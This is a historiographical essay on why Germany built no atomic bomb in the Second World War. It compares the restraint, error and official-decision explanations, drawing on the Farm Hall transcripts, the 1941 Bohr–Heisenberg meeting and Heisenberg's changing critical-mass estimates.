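The claim that the physicists had refused to build a bomb dates from August 1945. British intelligence was then secretly recording ten captured German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house in England. After the news of Hiroshima, von Weizsäcker told the others that they had failed because "all the physicists didn't want to do it, on principle". Hahn answered that he did not believe this. Erich Bagge, who had worked on enrichment, told Diebner that the claim was absurd, because it might be true of von Weizsäcker but not of all of them. Walker treats the conversation as the beginning of a legend.

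The journalist Robert Jungk spread the idea in *Brighter than a Thousand Suns* (1956), which described a secret plan to keep the bomb from Hitler for moral reasons. Jungk later regretted helping "propagate a legend", according to the Harvard physicist and historian Gerald Holton.

Heisenberg claimed less than Jungk did. In *Two Letters from Werner Heisenberg to Robert Jungk* (1956 and 1957), he reasoned that if a bomb had been impossible, the physicists would have had nothing to decide, and if it had been easy, they could not have prevented it. Because it was possible but enormously difficult, he argued, they had "a decisive amount of influence". They could truthfully tell officials either that a bomb would probably come too late or that with every conceivable effort it might still come in time. He denied having belonged to the resistance and wrote that he felt ashamed before the friends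 who had died for trying to overthrow Hitler in July 1944.

The American journalist Thomas Powers made the fullest case for Heisenberg in *Heisenberg's War* (1993). In The New York Review of Books in 2003, Powers argued that Heisenberg's actions are better evidence than anything he said. Heisenberg persuaded officials that the bomb was too big, too expensive and too uncertain for Germany in wartime, and the military gave it up by mid-1942. But a physicist who believed this would have given the same advice, so the advice alone doesn't show that Heisenberg wanted to prevent the bomb.

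Popp and de Klerk tried to avoid this difficulty in 2023 by looking at what the scientists left undone. The Germans knew from 1940 that a reactor would produce a new explosive, but they did no experiments on element 94. They never combined their heavy water in one large pile. Germany brought in 370 tonnes of uranium oxide from Belgium during the war, but none of it went to the project. Heisenberg and Diebner supplied too little uranium for Harteck's dry-ice pile of 1940. Heisenberg later admitted that he had opposed the pile, and complained that Harteck wanted to "do the whole project at once".

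Popp and de Klerk list twelve such peculiarities, all of which delayed the project. They think this cannot be a coincidence and write that "there must have been a strategy." In their view, Heisenberg wanted to continue modest reactor research and avoid any success that would impress politicians. He said much the same in an interview in the late 1960s, recalling the fear that someone would say, "Now let's go for the atomic bomb."

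Most of the scientists had safe, comfortable work and did not want to lose it, so this version does not require a conspiracy or even a moral objection. Esau warned them that if they talked about a bomb and had not produced one within two years, they would be lost. Popp and de Klerk think the Army was also cautious because General Leeb feared that politicians would force a huge project on his office at the expense of more urgent weapons. Heisenberg also gave a partly selfish motive: "I wouldn't like to idealize this; we did it also for our personal safety."

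Some of what the scientists did does not fit this account. In 1941 von Weizsäcker applied for a patent on using a reactor to make element 94, although he supposedly hoped to avoid stirring up interest in it as an explosive. In early 1942, when the project was in danger of closing, scientists stressed its possible military uses, including explosives, to keep their money and staff. They may only have wanted to save their research, but they risked encouraging the interest in a bomb that the strategy was meant to prevent.

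The argument from a pattern is also weaker than it looks, because Popp and de Klerk chose all twelve features from those that had held the project back. One of the twelve was the rejection of graphite, a decision that Popp and colleagues now consider correct. The 2023 article concedes that its interpretation cannot be proved, because no internal papers of the Army Ordnance Office survive. In 2026 Popp, de Klerk and Reed wrote that "we will never know" whether the physicists had kept their distance from a bomb out of caution towards a brutal regime.

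A statement of intent from the war years would make the case much stronger. Paul Rosbaud, a scientific editor in Berlin, told the Alsos mission in 1945 that Heisenberg and others had written to colleagues abroad at the start of the war, promising to do only basic research. Popp and de Klerk report that the letter is missing from what remains of one recipient's archive in Delft.

### Error

Samuel Goudsmit, a Dutch-born physicist and the scientific head of the Alsos mission, gave a harsher explanation in *Alsos* (1947). Jonothan Logan, who had worked with Goudsmit at a physics journal, restated and defended it in a letter in *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German 'A-Bomb'* (Physics Today, 1991). Goudsmit had emphasised that the Germans felt no urgency because they believed they were far ahead, that Nazi officials interfered with the work, that the physicists greatly overestimated the difficulty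 of a bomb, and that the war itself hindered the work.

Logan thinks the overestimate mattered most. No government will pay for a bomb factory unless scientists can say that the bomb would work and that a factory could make enough explosive. The German physicists thought the task was even harder than it was, so they never asked for the factory. They later admitted the overestimate. Von Weizsäcker said in a 1974 Harvard lecture that "this was sufficient reason not to try it".

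Logan also argues that Germany could have afforded the early steps. Fermi's first self-sustaining pile cost no more than a million dollars and used six tons of uranium metal, when the Germans had about seven and a half tons divided between rival groups. This comparison makes the German position look better than it was, because Fermi's pile also contained some 36 tons of uranium oxide. Logan makes a stronger point about plutonium, on which the Allies carried out more than a thousand experiments and the Germans none.

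According to this argument, nobody corrected the mistakes because of Nazi rule. About a quarter of Germany's physics professors had to leave in 1933. Frisch lost his post in Hamburg that year because he was Jewish, and Peierls, who came from a Jewish family in Berlin, was abroad and did not return. Otherwise, the two men who first worked out how a uranium-235 bomb could function might have been in Germany in 1940. The officials who remained were often poor judges of the science. Schumann, who oversaw the project for the Army, was an expert on the physics of piano strings, and the physicists called him the professor of military music.

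Two later writers put more weight on Heisenberg's physics. The historian Paul Lawrence Rose argued in *Heisenberg and the Nazi Atomic Bomb Project* (1998) that Heisenberg misunderstood how a bomb worked and so expected it to need an impossible amount of uranium-235. Rose's reply to Walker's review of the book, *Heisenberg, the bomb and the historical record* (1999), accused Walker of distorting the record. The physicist Jeremy Bernstein, who edited the Farm Hall transcripts, also concluded that the Germans had not understood the basic problems of a bomb.

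Goudsmit first concluded that the Germans never thought of a bomb that used fast neutrons, but later acknowledged that the senior physicists had the right idea in theory. Logan accepts this, but doubts that the idea helped the project as a whole. In 1948 Heisenberg sent Goudsmit his evidence that the Germans had understood fast-neutron bombs and plutonium. It consisted of a speculation by Bothe about the rare element protactinium, a lecture slide from 1942 that Heisenberg redrew from memory, and von Weizsäcker's 1940 report on a reactor-made explosive. None of these was a calculation of how much material a bomb would need.

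The physicist Klaus Gottstein, who worked under Heisenberg after the war, thinks the Allies were themselves confused, and that their prejudices led them to mistake the small test reactor they found in April 1945 for an inadequate attempt at a bomb. Logan denies that Goudsmit ever said any existing German reactor was meant to be a bomb.

A sound German estimate of the critical mass from before 1945 would refute the claim that Heisenberg never understood the bomb, but not the milder claim that he understood the principle and exaggerated the difficulty. Proponents of either claim must explain why the mistake lasted, since Compton's committee also first considered a slow-neutron bomb. British work helped correct the Americans within months, but secrecy kept that work from the Germans.

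### Official choice

Walker, an American historian, based his account on the project's own secret reports, which he studied for a doctoral thesis and then a book, *German National Socialism and the Quest for Nuclear Power* (1989). In *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb* (1990), he rejected both older explanations. He argued, against Heisenberg, that the project was a nuclear weapons programme and, against Goudsmit, that the Germans knew what they were doing.

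Walker set out the argument briefly in PBS's *Nazis and the Bomb*. While Germany was winning quickly, it did not need a new kind of weapon. The Army did not ask its scientists when they could deliver one until the winter of 1941–42, when the war became a long struggle. They replied that a bomb was possible in principle but could not be ready soon. Walker considers the Army's decision to keep the research at laboratory scale a reasonable one. The V-2 shows that Germany's leaders would pay for a huge weapons project when they wanted one. Walker describes Heisenberg and his colleagues as "neither heroes nor villains".

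This explanation relies mainly on wartime documents and does not depend on anyone's hidden motives. It also makes sense of the American decision. *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (Reed, 2025), a review of Walker's latest book, points out that the months from autumn 1941 to mid-1942 were decisive in both countries. The Germans gave the bomb a lower priority because they thought it too difficult to make during the war, while the Americans expanded their work because they thought a bomb might decide a long war.

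Logan objected that Walker's main evidence was a single anonymous report from the Army Ordnance Office and that relying on it showed "an extraordinary faith in committee organization charts". American and British physicists repeatedly persuaded cautious officials to change their minds. Heisenberg had a chance to do the same when he met Speer, who was powerful enough to override the Army's decision.

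Another correspondent in the same issue of Physics Today objected to calling the project a weapons programme. At the first meeting in September 1939, the Army asked the scientists to find out whether nuclear energy could be produced on a technical scale. A negative answer would also be useful, because Germany could then be certain that the enemy would not have nuclear energy either. Of about 150 reports written by February 1942, only one dealt explicitly with uranium as an explosive. It was six pages long and proposed mixing enriched uranium oxide with water, which would have made a very poor bomb. The Army clearly had military reasons for starting the research, but "weapons programme" suggests more work on weapons than the scientists did.

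Reed admires Walker's command of detail but disagrees with him about Heisenberg. Walker wrote that Heisenberg hardly had a comprehensive understanding of bomb physics by the summer of 1942, but that nobody in Britain or the United States had one either. Reed replies that by November 1941 British and American papers had considered the critical mass, the force of the explosion, how to trigger the bomb and the danger of it going off too early. No comparable German work is known. The Allies still had much to learn in 1942, but Reed is right that they understood more than the Germans did.

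To stand on its own, Walker's explanation also requires that the scientists gave the Army honest and roughly accurate advice. If they deliberately exaggerated the difficulties, the Army's decision was partly the result of their restraint, and if they exaggerated by mistake, it was partly the result of their error.

### How hard the scientists tried

Walker and his critics disagree most sharply about how hard the Germans tried to build a bomb. In a passage of his 2024 book that Popp and colleagues quote, Walker wrote that whether the Germans tried "depends on the meaning of 'try'". He held that they did not make an industrial effort but did work "as hard as they could" with the materials they had.

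Popp and colleagues reject the second half of this. Their best argument is that working out the theory of a bomb required hardly any materials. Frisch and Peierls apparently did it in only a few days, without official orders, while Heisenberg gave the explosive about half a page in a 42-page report on reactors. A shortage of uranium or heavy water cannot explain why neither he nor anyone else in the project followed this up with a proper study of how a bomb would work.

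Popp and colleagues are less persuasive about Otto Hahn. Walker wrote in 1989 that nobody had tried harder than Hahn to produce small samples of plutonium. They call this mistaken because, without a cyclotron, Hahn could make only trillionths of a gram, and plutonium decays too slowly for him to detect so little by its radioactivity. This shows that Hahn could not have succeeded, but Walker's claim was about how hard he tried.

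Walker has sometimes rated the scientists' effort lower. In the PBS essay he wrote that most of them "clearly did not push as hard as they could have" to make atomic bombs. He made an exception for Diebner's group, which he credited with the disputed nuclear test of 1945. In *Eine Waffenschmiede?*, a study of Heisenberg's institute, Walker (2014) described the physicists there as "clearly ambivalent" about work they knew could lead to bombs.

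These statements are compatible if working hard at an assigned task is different from campaigning for a bigger one. The pile and centrifuge experiments show real effort. Popp and colleagues make the stronger case on the physics of the bomb, but we cannot tell from the missing work why it was not done. Heisenberg may have feared where it would lead, thought it pointless in wartime, or been more interested in other physics. He published three long papers on elementary particles in 1943 and 1944 and edited a book on cosmic rays.

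### The visit to Bohr in September 1941

The most famous evidence about Heisenberg's motives is an unrecorded conversation with Bohr, who had been his teacher and close friend in the 1920s, when they worked together on quantum mechanics. Heisenberg was in Copenhagen from 15 to 21 September 1941, and von Weizsäcker came too. Germany had occupied Denmark the year before, and Heisenberg had official permission to lecture at the German cultural institute, which Bohr and his colleagues boycotted.

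Heisenberg described their talk in his January 1957 letter to Jungk, who printed an extract in later editions of his book. Bohr read the extract in the Danish edition and drafted a reply that he never sent. His family found the draft in his copy of the book after his death. It is available as *Bohr to Heisenberg 1956*, although he must have written it in late 1957 or early 1958.

| | Heisenberg's account | Bohr's draft reply |
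|---|---|---|
| Place | An evening walk, to avoid German surveillance | Bohr's room at his institute |
| What Heisenberg said about a bomb | It was possible in principle, but needed a huge effort that he hoped nobody would manage during the war | Under his leadership, Germany was doing everything to develop atomic weapons |
| How Bohr reacted | With shock that a bomb was possible | With silence; any shock was at the news that Germany was in a race for the bomb |
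| An agreement among physicists | Heisenberg asked whether physicists everywhere could agree not to work on bombs, and Bohr thought it hopeless | No mention |
| The war | No mention of a German victory in the conversation | Heisenberg and von Weizsäcker were convinced that Germany would win |

Heisenberg's wife, Elisabeth, later went further, writing that he wanted to let Bohr know that Germany neither would nor could build a bomb, in the hope that the Americans would then abandon theirs. Bohr's son Aage contradicted the story of a proposed agreement, writing in *The War Years and the Prospects Raised by the Atomic Weapons* (1967) that nobody had mentioned any such plan, either on this visit or when another German physicist, Hans Jensen, came later. According to Aage, his father had the impression that Heisenberg thought atomic weapons could decide the war if it lasted long enough.

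Interest in the meeting grew after Michael Frayn's play *Copenhagen* (1998). The Bohr family had meant to keep Bohr's papers about it closed until 2012, but published them in February 2002. The papers were ten notes and drafts by Bohr and a letter from Heisenberg. In the last drafts Bohr was still asking who in the German government had authorised Heisenberg to discuss such a secret.

Holton concluded that Bohr had contradicted every major point of Heisenberg's account and that attempts to reconcile the two versions had failed. In *New insights?* (2002), Gottstein argued that the two versions were compatible. In his view, Heisenberg acted on his own initiative and at great personal risk, but Bohr broke off the conversation before he could raise the idea of an agreement. That would explain why the Bohrs knew nothing of the idea, but it conflicts with Heisenberg's letter of 1957, in which he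 says that he did ask and that Bohr answered.

Neither man's memory is reliable enough to settle the matter. Heisenberg warned Jungk that his wording could not be accurate after so many years, and he placed the visit in late October. Bohr wrote that he remembered "every word of our conversations", but the Niels Bohr Archive's *Release of documents relating to 1941 Bohr-Heisenberg meeting* notes that he repeatedly misdated the meeting and that his papers are unfinished drafts written at least sixteen years after it.

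The earliest document is a letter that Heisenberg wrote to his wife during the visit, which his family released in 2003. It does not mention bombs or uranium, but this shows little because Heisenberg had the censors in mind. He wrote that in political conversations at Bohr's house it became "my assigned part to defend our system", which supports Bohr's memory of how Heisenberg talked about the war. But he also described a pleasant last evening when Bohr read aloud and he played a Mozart sonata. If the talk about bombs had already happened, it had not ended the friendship at once.

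Even a perfect transcript of Heisenberg's conversation with Bohr would not explain why Germany built no bomb. Both men agreed that Heisenberg spoke of atomic weapons as a real possibility. He might have done so because he wanted Bohr's help in preventing them, or because he was working on them and thought Germany was winning. The visit also took place about three months before the Army decided to give up the project, and nothing Bohr said affected that decision. Holton and Powers, who disagree about almost everything else, both think the meeting made little difference to the bomb. Reed adds that if Bohr had passed on a message that the Germans were not building one, the Allies would probably have taken it for a deception.

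### The captured cyclotrons

Bohr's institute also had a cyclotron, a gift from the Rockefeller Foundation. It was already working when Germany occupied Denmark and could have produced the first German samples of element 94. According to Popp and de Klerk, Heisenberg blocked a plan to move it to Berlin. In 2026 they and Reed added that von Weizsäcker, whose father was state secretary at the German foreign ministry, had helped Heisenberg.

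Heisenberg defended the institute again after Bohr escaped to Sweden in the autumn of 1943. German forces occupied the building that December, and a commission under Heisenberg found that the institute was not doing war work and recommended returning it to the Danes. Popp and de Klerk date the commission to early 1942. This must be a mistake for early 1944, since Bohr was still in Copenhagen in 1942 and the occupation of the building ended in February 1944.

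Supporters of the restraint explanation can say that Heisenberg denied the project the cyclotron, the instrument it most needed for work on plutonium. But Popp and de Klerk write that he was protecting Bohr, and friendship is enough to explain what he did. He may also not have appreciated how much the project needed the cyclotron, which would fit the explanation that stresses his errors. And the Army could have insisted, as it did in Paris when it confiscated Joliot-Curie's laboratory in July 1940. Neither article dates the plan to move the cyclotron, so the effect of blocking it is uncertain. In 1940 or 1941 this could have held back research on plutonium, but by 1944 another cyclotron would have come far too late for a wartime bomb.

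There is better evidence that another physicist, Wolfgang Gentner of Heidelberg, deliberately obstructed research in Paris. The Army put him in charge of completing Joliot-Curie's cyclotron, which began working in the winter of 1941–42. Gentner had agreed with Joliot-Curie that nobody would use it for military purposes, and a technician made sure that it was out of order whenever a member of the Uranium Club wanted it. After someone denounced Gentner for being too friendly to the French, the authorities ordered him home, but his successor kept to the arrangement. At least two German physicists therefore obstructed nuclear research, which makes restraint by others easier to believe but does not show that Heisenberg did the same.

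### What would decide between them

Because the motives are hard to recover, the argument depends largely on two questions of fact. One is what Heisenberg understood about a bomb before August 1945. If he knew roughly how it would work and how much uranium-235 it needed, those who blame error lose their central premise. If he did not know, he had no secret to keep from the Army, and restraint could only mean that he avoided finding out. Frayn suggested this when he wrote that if Heisenberg withheld the knowledge, "it was from himself".

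The other question is whether Germany could have built a bomb in time. If it could not, the Army was right, and neither reluctance nor mistakes changed the outcome. Reed took this position in his 2025 review, where he called the debate about Heisenberg's understanding "largely pointless". A year later, with Popp and de Klerk, he allowed that Germany would have had a very small chance of building a few plutonium bombs if it had begun a determined programme by about mid-1940. If that is right, the Army's decision in the winter of 1941–42 came too late to matter, and the main question is why nobody started one eighteen months earlier, when the scientists first learned of element 94.

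## What Heisenberg understood about a bomb

Nobody has found a wartime paper in which Heisenberg calculated the critical mass of uranium-235. The best evidence of what he knew comes from the night of 6 August 1945, when British intelligence secretly recorded him trying to explain the Hiroshima bomb to Hahn. His method implied a critical mass of more than twelve tonnes, about 250 times the true figure. Eight days later he came close to the right answer, using a formula he had derived in 1939.

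### The recordings at Farm Hall

The British held ten Germans at Farm Hall, near Cambridge, from 3 July 1945 to 3 January 1946. Nine had taken part in the uranium project: Heisenberg, Hahn, Harteck, Diebner, Gerlach, Bagge, von Weizsäcker, Wirtz and the physicist Horst Korsching. The tenth, the Nobel laureate Max von Laue, had not.

Hidden microphones picked up their conversations, which the listeners recorded on shellac discs. Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* (2022) reports that the staff transcribed the passages they thought important, summarised others, and resurfaced the discs for reuse. Apart from a few passages in German, only an English translation survives, and the speakers' tone of voice is lost. The listeners were mainly interested in what the Germans knew about building a bomb, so the transcripts are fuller on that than on most subjects. They remained secret until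 1992, although Groves had printed extracts in his memoirs thirty years earlier.

The men's words would be less reliable as evidence if they suspected microphones. Three days after they arrived, Diebner wondered aloud whether the house was bugged. Heisenberg laughed and said that the British were "not as cute as all that" and did not know real Gestapo methods. *The Theory of Nuclear Explosives That Heisenberg Did not Present to the German Military* (Meyer and Schwarz, 2015) also cites a later account by Heisenberg's wife, who wrote that he had meant the remark as a joke at the expense of anyone listening. She also wrote that some of the men searched behind the pictures and under the carpet.

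Charles Frank, a British physicist who introduced one edition of the transcripts, found no sign that the Germans had tried to feed information to the listeners. Gerlach's conversation with Hahn and Harteck on 6 August supports him. Gerlach warned them not to admit "in front of these two Englishmen" that the Germans should have done more, so he evidently thought he could speak freely when the officers were out of the room.

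### The news of Hiroshima

Much of that night's talk is in *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*, an abridged version of the official translation on GHDI, an online archive of German history. Shortly before dinner on 6 August, the British officer in charge told Hahn that the BBC had announced an atomic bomb. Hahn said he felt personally responsible for hundreds of thousands of deaths, and needed a good deal of alcohol before he could go down to dinner and tell the others. The ten men heard the official announcement at nine o'clock. *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project* (Gottstein, 2016) puts the first news at six o'clock and dates the later broadcast to 5 August, which must be a slip.

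Between the two announcements, Heisenberg refused to believe that the bomb had anything to do with uranium. He suggested some American amateur had bluffed the authorities. He was willing to believe the Americans had ten tons of enriched uranium, but not ten tons of pure uranium-235. Hahn asked why Heisenberg used to tell him that 50 kilograms would be enough, when he now said it would take two tons. Heisenberg said he would rather not commit himself for the moment, but that the neutrons' "mean free paths are pretty big". The mean free path is the average distance a neutron travels before it hits a nucleus.

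After nine o'clock nobody could doubt the news. Harteck guessed that the Americans had separated the uranium with huge numbers of mass spectrographs, which was close to Lawrence's electromagnetic method. Heisenberg agreed that this would be possible on such a scale. Gerlach went to his room and wept, and the others argued about why Germany had failed.

On 8 August the ten men agreed on a memorandum about their wartime work, which stated that a bomb had not seemed feasible with the technical means available in Germany. Von Laue later called this the *Lesart*, the agreed version. The conversations of 6 August are more valuable than most later testimony because the men had not yet settled on a common account.

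### Heisenberg's estimate on the night of 6 August

Later that evening Hahn asked Heisenberg in private how the bomb exploded. Heisenberg began correctly. He said that only fast neutrons would work, and that in pure uranium-235 each neutron would split a nucleus and produce two more, doubling the number of neutrons at every step.

Meyer and Schwarz reprint the rest of his explanation. Heisenberg wanted about 10²⁴ neutrons, which would mean splitting roughly as many nuclei as there are in 400 grams of uranium-235. Eighty doublings produce that number, because 2⁸⁰ is about 1.2 × 10²⁴. He took the mean free path to be about 6 centimetres, and treated the 80 steps as a random walk, in which each step goes in a random direction. Because the steps partly cancel out, the typical distance from the start grows only with the square root of their number:

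6 cm × √80 ≈ 54 cm

Heisenberg concluded that the bomb needed a lump with a radius of about 54 centimetres, and that this "would be about a ton". He also had the weight wrong. Uranium is about 19 times as dense as water, so a sphere of that size would weigh about 12.5 tonnes. Bernstein gives 13 tons in his notes to the transcripts.

Meyer and Schwarz think the "ten tons" in the transcript of the dinner conversation should read "two tons", since Hahn repeated that figure. But ten tons is much closer to what the random-walk calculation actually gives, so Heisenberg may have been thinking in terms of a random walk before Hahn asked him to explain the bomb.

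### Why this was the wrong question

Heisenberg asked how large a lump of uranium must be for a neutron's descendants to remain inside it through all 80 generations. But one neutron from each fission is enough to sustain a chain reaction, so the lump does not need to keep nearly all of them.

Suppose that each fission releases two neutrons, that 40% of the neutrons escape and that the rest all cause fissions. A hundred fissions release 200 neutrons, of which 80 escape and 120 cause new fissions. The reaction grows by a fifth in each generation despite these losses. At the critical mass, half of the neutrons would escape and the reaction would only just sustain itself.

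The number of generations affects how much energy the reaction releases, but it does not affect this balance. In Heisenberg's estimate, a larger explosion would require more doublings and therefore a larger critical mass, a sign that he was calculating something else.

The critical mass of a bare sphere of uranium-235 is about 50 kilograms, with a radius of about 8.5 centimetres. Heisenberg's figure for the radius was more than six times too large, and the corresponding mass was about 250 times too large.

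Frisch and Peierls had erred in the opposite direction in 1940. Their critical radius of 2.1 centimetres implied a mass of less than a kilogram, which is less than a fiftieth of the true figure. *Predictions of critical radii for reactors and bombs 1939–45* (2025) reconstructs how they probably arrived at it. Frisch assumed a fission cross section of 10 barns, several times too large, which made the uranium seem far more effective than it is. Their approach was right but their data were poor, whereas Heisenberg's random-walk calculation would have given the wrong answer even with perfect data.

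### The lecture of 14 August

On 14 August Heisenberg gave the other prisoners a lecture on how the bomb worked. This time he used the diffusion equation, which describes how neutrons spread through a material while fission adds to their number. He explained that a small sphere loses more neutrons through its surface than it produces inside. In a very large sphere the loss hardly matters, and the number of neutrons grows exponentially. The critical size lies between the two.

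Heisenberg obtained a radius of 6.2 centimetres, or a mass of about 19 kilograms. This is less than the bare critical mass because he assumed a surrounding layer would send some escaping neutrons back. McCauley (2024), in *Heisenberg's 1939 reactor theory, Serber's 1943 Los Alamos Primer*, found that this was the same calculation the physicist Robert Serber presented to new staff at Los Alamos in 1943. Heisenberg also got numerical results close to Serber's, but he knew the cross section for fission by fast neutrons only to within a factor of five, between 0.5 and 2.5 barns.

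The American Institute of Physics' *Farm Hall Transcripts* notes that the 1993 German edition of the transcripts left out the lecture, so some readers would not have known about this recovery.

At Farm Hall, Heisenberg went from a hopeless method to the right one in eight days. McCauley's comparison makes this less surprising, because Heisenberg had derived the same formula for a spherical reactor in December 1939 and recalled it from memory. The formula also applies to a bomb, because at the critical size the reaction no longer depends on an outside source of neutrons. Paul Lawrence Rose, who blamed Germany's failure on Heisenberg's mistakes, thought instead that Heisenberg had misunderstood the critical mass throughout the war and then found the solution in a little over a week.

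Heisenberg also knew by 14 August that an aircraft had carried a bomb of this kind, which was enough to rule out a sphere of 13 tons.

### What he wrote during the war

Heisenberg devoted half a page of his 1939–40 reactor report to explosives. He wrote that an explosion was possible only in almost pure uranium-235, because even small amounts of uranium-238 would capture the neutrons at a "resonance", an energy at which uranium-238 absorbs them especially strongly. He did not estimate how much uranium-235 would be needed.

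Meyer and Schwarz read the demand for nearly pure uranium-235 as proof that Heisenberg had fast neutrons in mind, because with so little uranium-238 to absorb the neutrons there would be no need to slow them down. Bohr had already published that uranium-235 splits with both fast and slow neutrons. Popp and de Klerk take the same passage as evidence of confusion. Neutrons reach the resonance only after slowing down a great deal, as they do in a reactor, whereas in a bomb they cause fission while still fast. This second reading fits Heisenberg's wording better, because he would have had little reason to mention the resonance if he had been thinking about fast neutrons.

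The theory in the rest of the report is much better than the half-page on explosives. Heisenberg imagined a source of neutrons at the centre of a uranium sphere and calculated how many neutrons would escape for each one the source supplied. This ratio rises with the size of the sphere and becomes infinite at the critical radius, where the reaction can run without the source. Heisenberg gave this radius no name. Rose took the ratio to compare escaping neutrons with those produced by fission inside the sphere, and used this reading to date the random-walk idea to 1940. Meyer and Schwarz show that Rose misread the definition, so the report does not support his date.

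In *Heisenberg and the critical mass* (2002), Bernstein found it remarkable that Heisenberg had not gone on to ask how much pure uranium-235 an explosion would need. *Predictions of critical radii* also concludes that he apparently did not calculate this before the Farm Hall lecture. The calculation needed little further mathematics, but it also required a figure for fission by fast neutrons, and Popp and colleagues found no work on fast neutrons and uranium-235 anywhere in the German project.

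Paul Müller, a young theorist at the Berlin institute, wrote the project's one report on uranium as an explosive in May 1940. The bomb he proposed was in effect a runaway reactor that used slow neutrons. According to the historian Rainer Karlsch, the report came out of reactor calculations that Heisenberg had asked Müller and two others to work on. Meyer and Schwarz doubt that Heisenberg believed in the idea, and suggest that he may have welcomed it because it helped to justify the funding, though there is no direct evidence for this. The work kept Müller out of the army for a time, but he was later called up and had died by the spring of 1942.

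*A lecture on bomb physics* (Heisenberg and Cassidy, 1995) contains a translation of a non-technical talk that Heisenberg gave to senior research officials in February 1942. The talk shows that he knew the basic ways of obtaining fissile material for a bomb. But he could have known that a bomb would need uranium-235 or element 94 without knowing how much.

### The figure of 10 to 100 kilograms

The Army's report of February 1942, *Energy Production from Uranium*, estimates that a bomb would need about 10 to 100 kilograms of explosive. The true value for uranium-235 is in the middle of this range. The estimate is the strongest evidence that somebody in Germany understood the critical mass, but the report does not name who supplied it.

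Walker attributes the figure to Heisenberg, regardless of who wrote the passage. Meyer and Schwarz agree, and call it conclusive evidence that Heisenberg knew the critical mass was on the order of kilograms. Bernstein was more cautious, telling them that someone in the Uranium Club seemed to have calculated it. Popp and de Klerk point out that the chapter on an explosive cites no secret reports. Another chapter describes fission of uranium-235 by slow neutrons and of uranium-238 by fast ones, but omits fission of uranium-235 by fast neutrons, the process a bomb uses.

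"Conclusive" is therefore too strong. Compton's committee in the United States gave a range of 2 to 100 kilograms in November 1941 after studying the theory, so the width of the German range does not show whether the figure was calculated or guessed. But the American estimate rested on physics that others could check, and nobody has found anything similar behind the German one.

Other evidence attributes estimates in kilograms to Heisenberg himself. Manfred von Ardenne, an inventor with a private laboratory in Berlin, wrote in his memoirs that both Heisenberg and Hahn had told him a few kilograms would be enough. Field Marshal Milch recalled asking Heisenberg in June 1942 how large a bomb would be needed to destroy a city such as London. Heisenberg reportedly replied that it would be about the size of a pineapple, though Bagge remembered him saying a football.

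| Occasion | Amount of uranium-235 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| To von Ardenne, probably November 1941 | A few kilograms | Von Ardenne's memoirs; his guest book confirms the visit |
| Army report, February 1942 | 10 to 100 kilograms, for either explosive | Wartime document with no named author |
| To Milch, June 1942 | The size of a pineapple or a football | Post-war recollections |
| To Hahn, during the war | 50 kilograms | Hahn's remark on 6 August 1945 |
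| At dinner, 6 August 1945 | Ten tons, or two tons | Farm Hall transcript |
| To Hahn, later that night | "About a ton"; really about 12.5 tonnes | Farm Hall transcript |
| Lecture, 14 August 1945 | Radius of 6.2 cm, about 19 kilograms | Farm Hall transcript |

Hahn's remark is the most valuable of the recollections because he made it within hours of hearing about Hiroshima, at dinner with the other prisoners, and was contradicting Heisenberg. It makes Heisenberg the most likely source of the Army's figure, since 50 kilograms falls within the Army's range, but it does not show that Heisenberg had calculated either number.

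### Never worked out, forgotten or hidden

Popp and de Klerk conclude from the estimate of 6 August that Heisenberg had never made the calculation before. Hans Bethe, a German-born physicist who had headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, thought so too. *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)*, a biographical essay, cites Bethe's opinion that the transcripts are the best proof that Heisenberg had not been interested in making a bomb.

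Gottstein thinks that Heisenberg had made a rough estimate during the war and then forgotten it. For three years he had worked on reactors, cosmic rays, elementary particles and philosophy. Carl Meyer, who co-wrote the 2015 study, considered it impossible for a physicist to forget even the order of magnitude of such an important number. Walker has called Heisenberg's performance that night a "temporary confusion".

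Meyer and Schwarz argue instead that Heisenberg knew the answer and concealed it. Goudsmit had misled him in May 1945 by saying that American physicists had had more important things to do than work on uranium. Heisenberg believed that Germany was ahead and, in their view, hoped to bargain with the Allies over German knowledge. They think he therefore quoted an obsolete pre-war figure in case anyone was listening. They explain the random walk, which came after the nine o'clock news, as a simple illustration for Hahn, a chemist.

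This explanation has several weaknesses. Heisenberg showed little sign of taking the possibility of microphones seriously. By the time he described the random walk, he knew that the Americans had a bomb, so he had no secret about the critical mass left to protect. Hahn had also reminded him of the 50-kilogram figure earlier that evening. If Heisenberg had known that this was about right, he could have given a simple explanation without a figure in tons.

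The evidence best fits the view that Heisenberg made a rough estimate during the war without a proper calculation. This accounts for the figures in kilograms and the lack of any paper deriving them. It also helps answer Bernstein's question of why Heisenberg would get the calculation wrong for Hahn if he had once done it correctly. If Heisenberg had only guessed at 50 kilograms, he had no method to repeat when Hahn asked him to explain it.

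### What the three explanations can make of this

Those who believe Heisenberg deliberately held back cannot easily claim that he hid a small critical mass from the Army, because the officials who might have ordered a bomb had the figure of 10 to 100 kilograms. They had it whether it came from him, directly or through someone he had told, or from someone else. Meyer and Schwarz answer that his important omission was in early 1940, when a theory of the bomb might have changed German policy. They think that by 1942 he revealed what he knew because he feared that someone else would work it out and cast doubt on his competence or loyalty, but nothing he wrote at the time confirms this.

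The evidence fits better with the idea that Heisenberg avoided finding out, since he left a short and obvious calculation undone for more than five years. On the night of 6 August he said that "at the bottom of my heart" he had been glad to be working on an engine, meaning a reactor, and not a bomb. But he would also have left the calculation undone if he thought it had no practical use. In a letter of 1 October 1941, which Gottstein quotes, he called the use of atomic energy for large-scale destruction a fantasy, though he did not rule it out for the distant future.

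The estimate of 6 August is good evidence that Heisenberg had not mastered the theory of a bomb, as those who blame error maintain, but not that an estimate in tons had put the Army off. Every figure anyone has linked to him from 1941 and 1942 is in kilograms, and the only sources for a figure in tons are the conversations of August 1945. Rose's argument requires Heisenberg to have made the mistake before the Army lost interest. A milder argument from error remains possible, because the project lacked a theory with which to explain to officials how a bomb worked and how powerful it would be. Bagge made a related complaint to Diebner that night, saying that Heisenberg had failed to convince anyone that everything depended on separating isotopes. Bagge added that he had built his own separation apparatus against Heisenberg's wishes.

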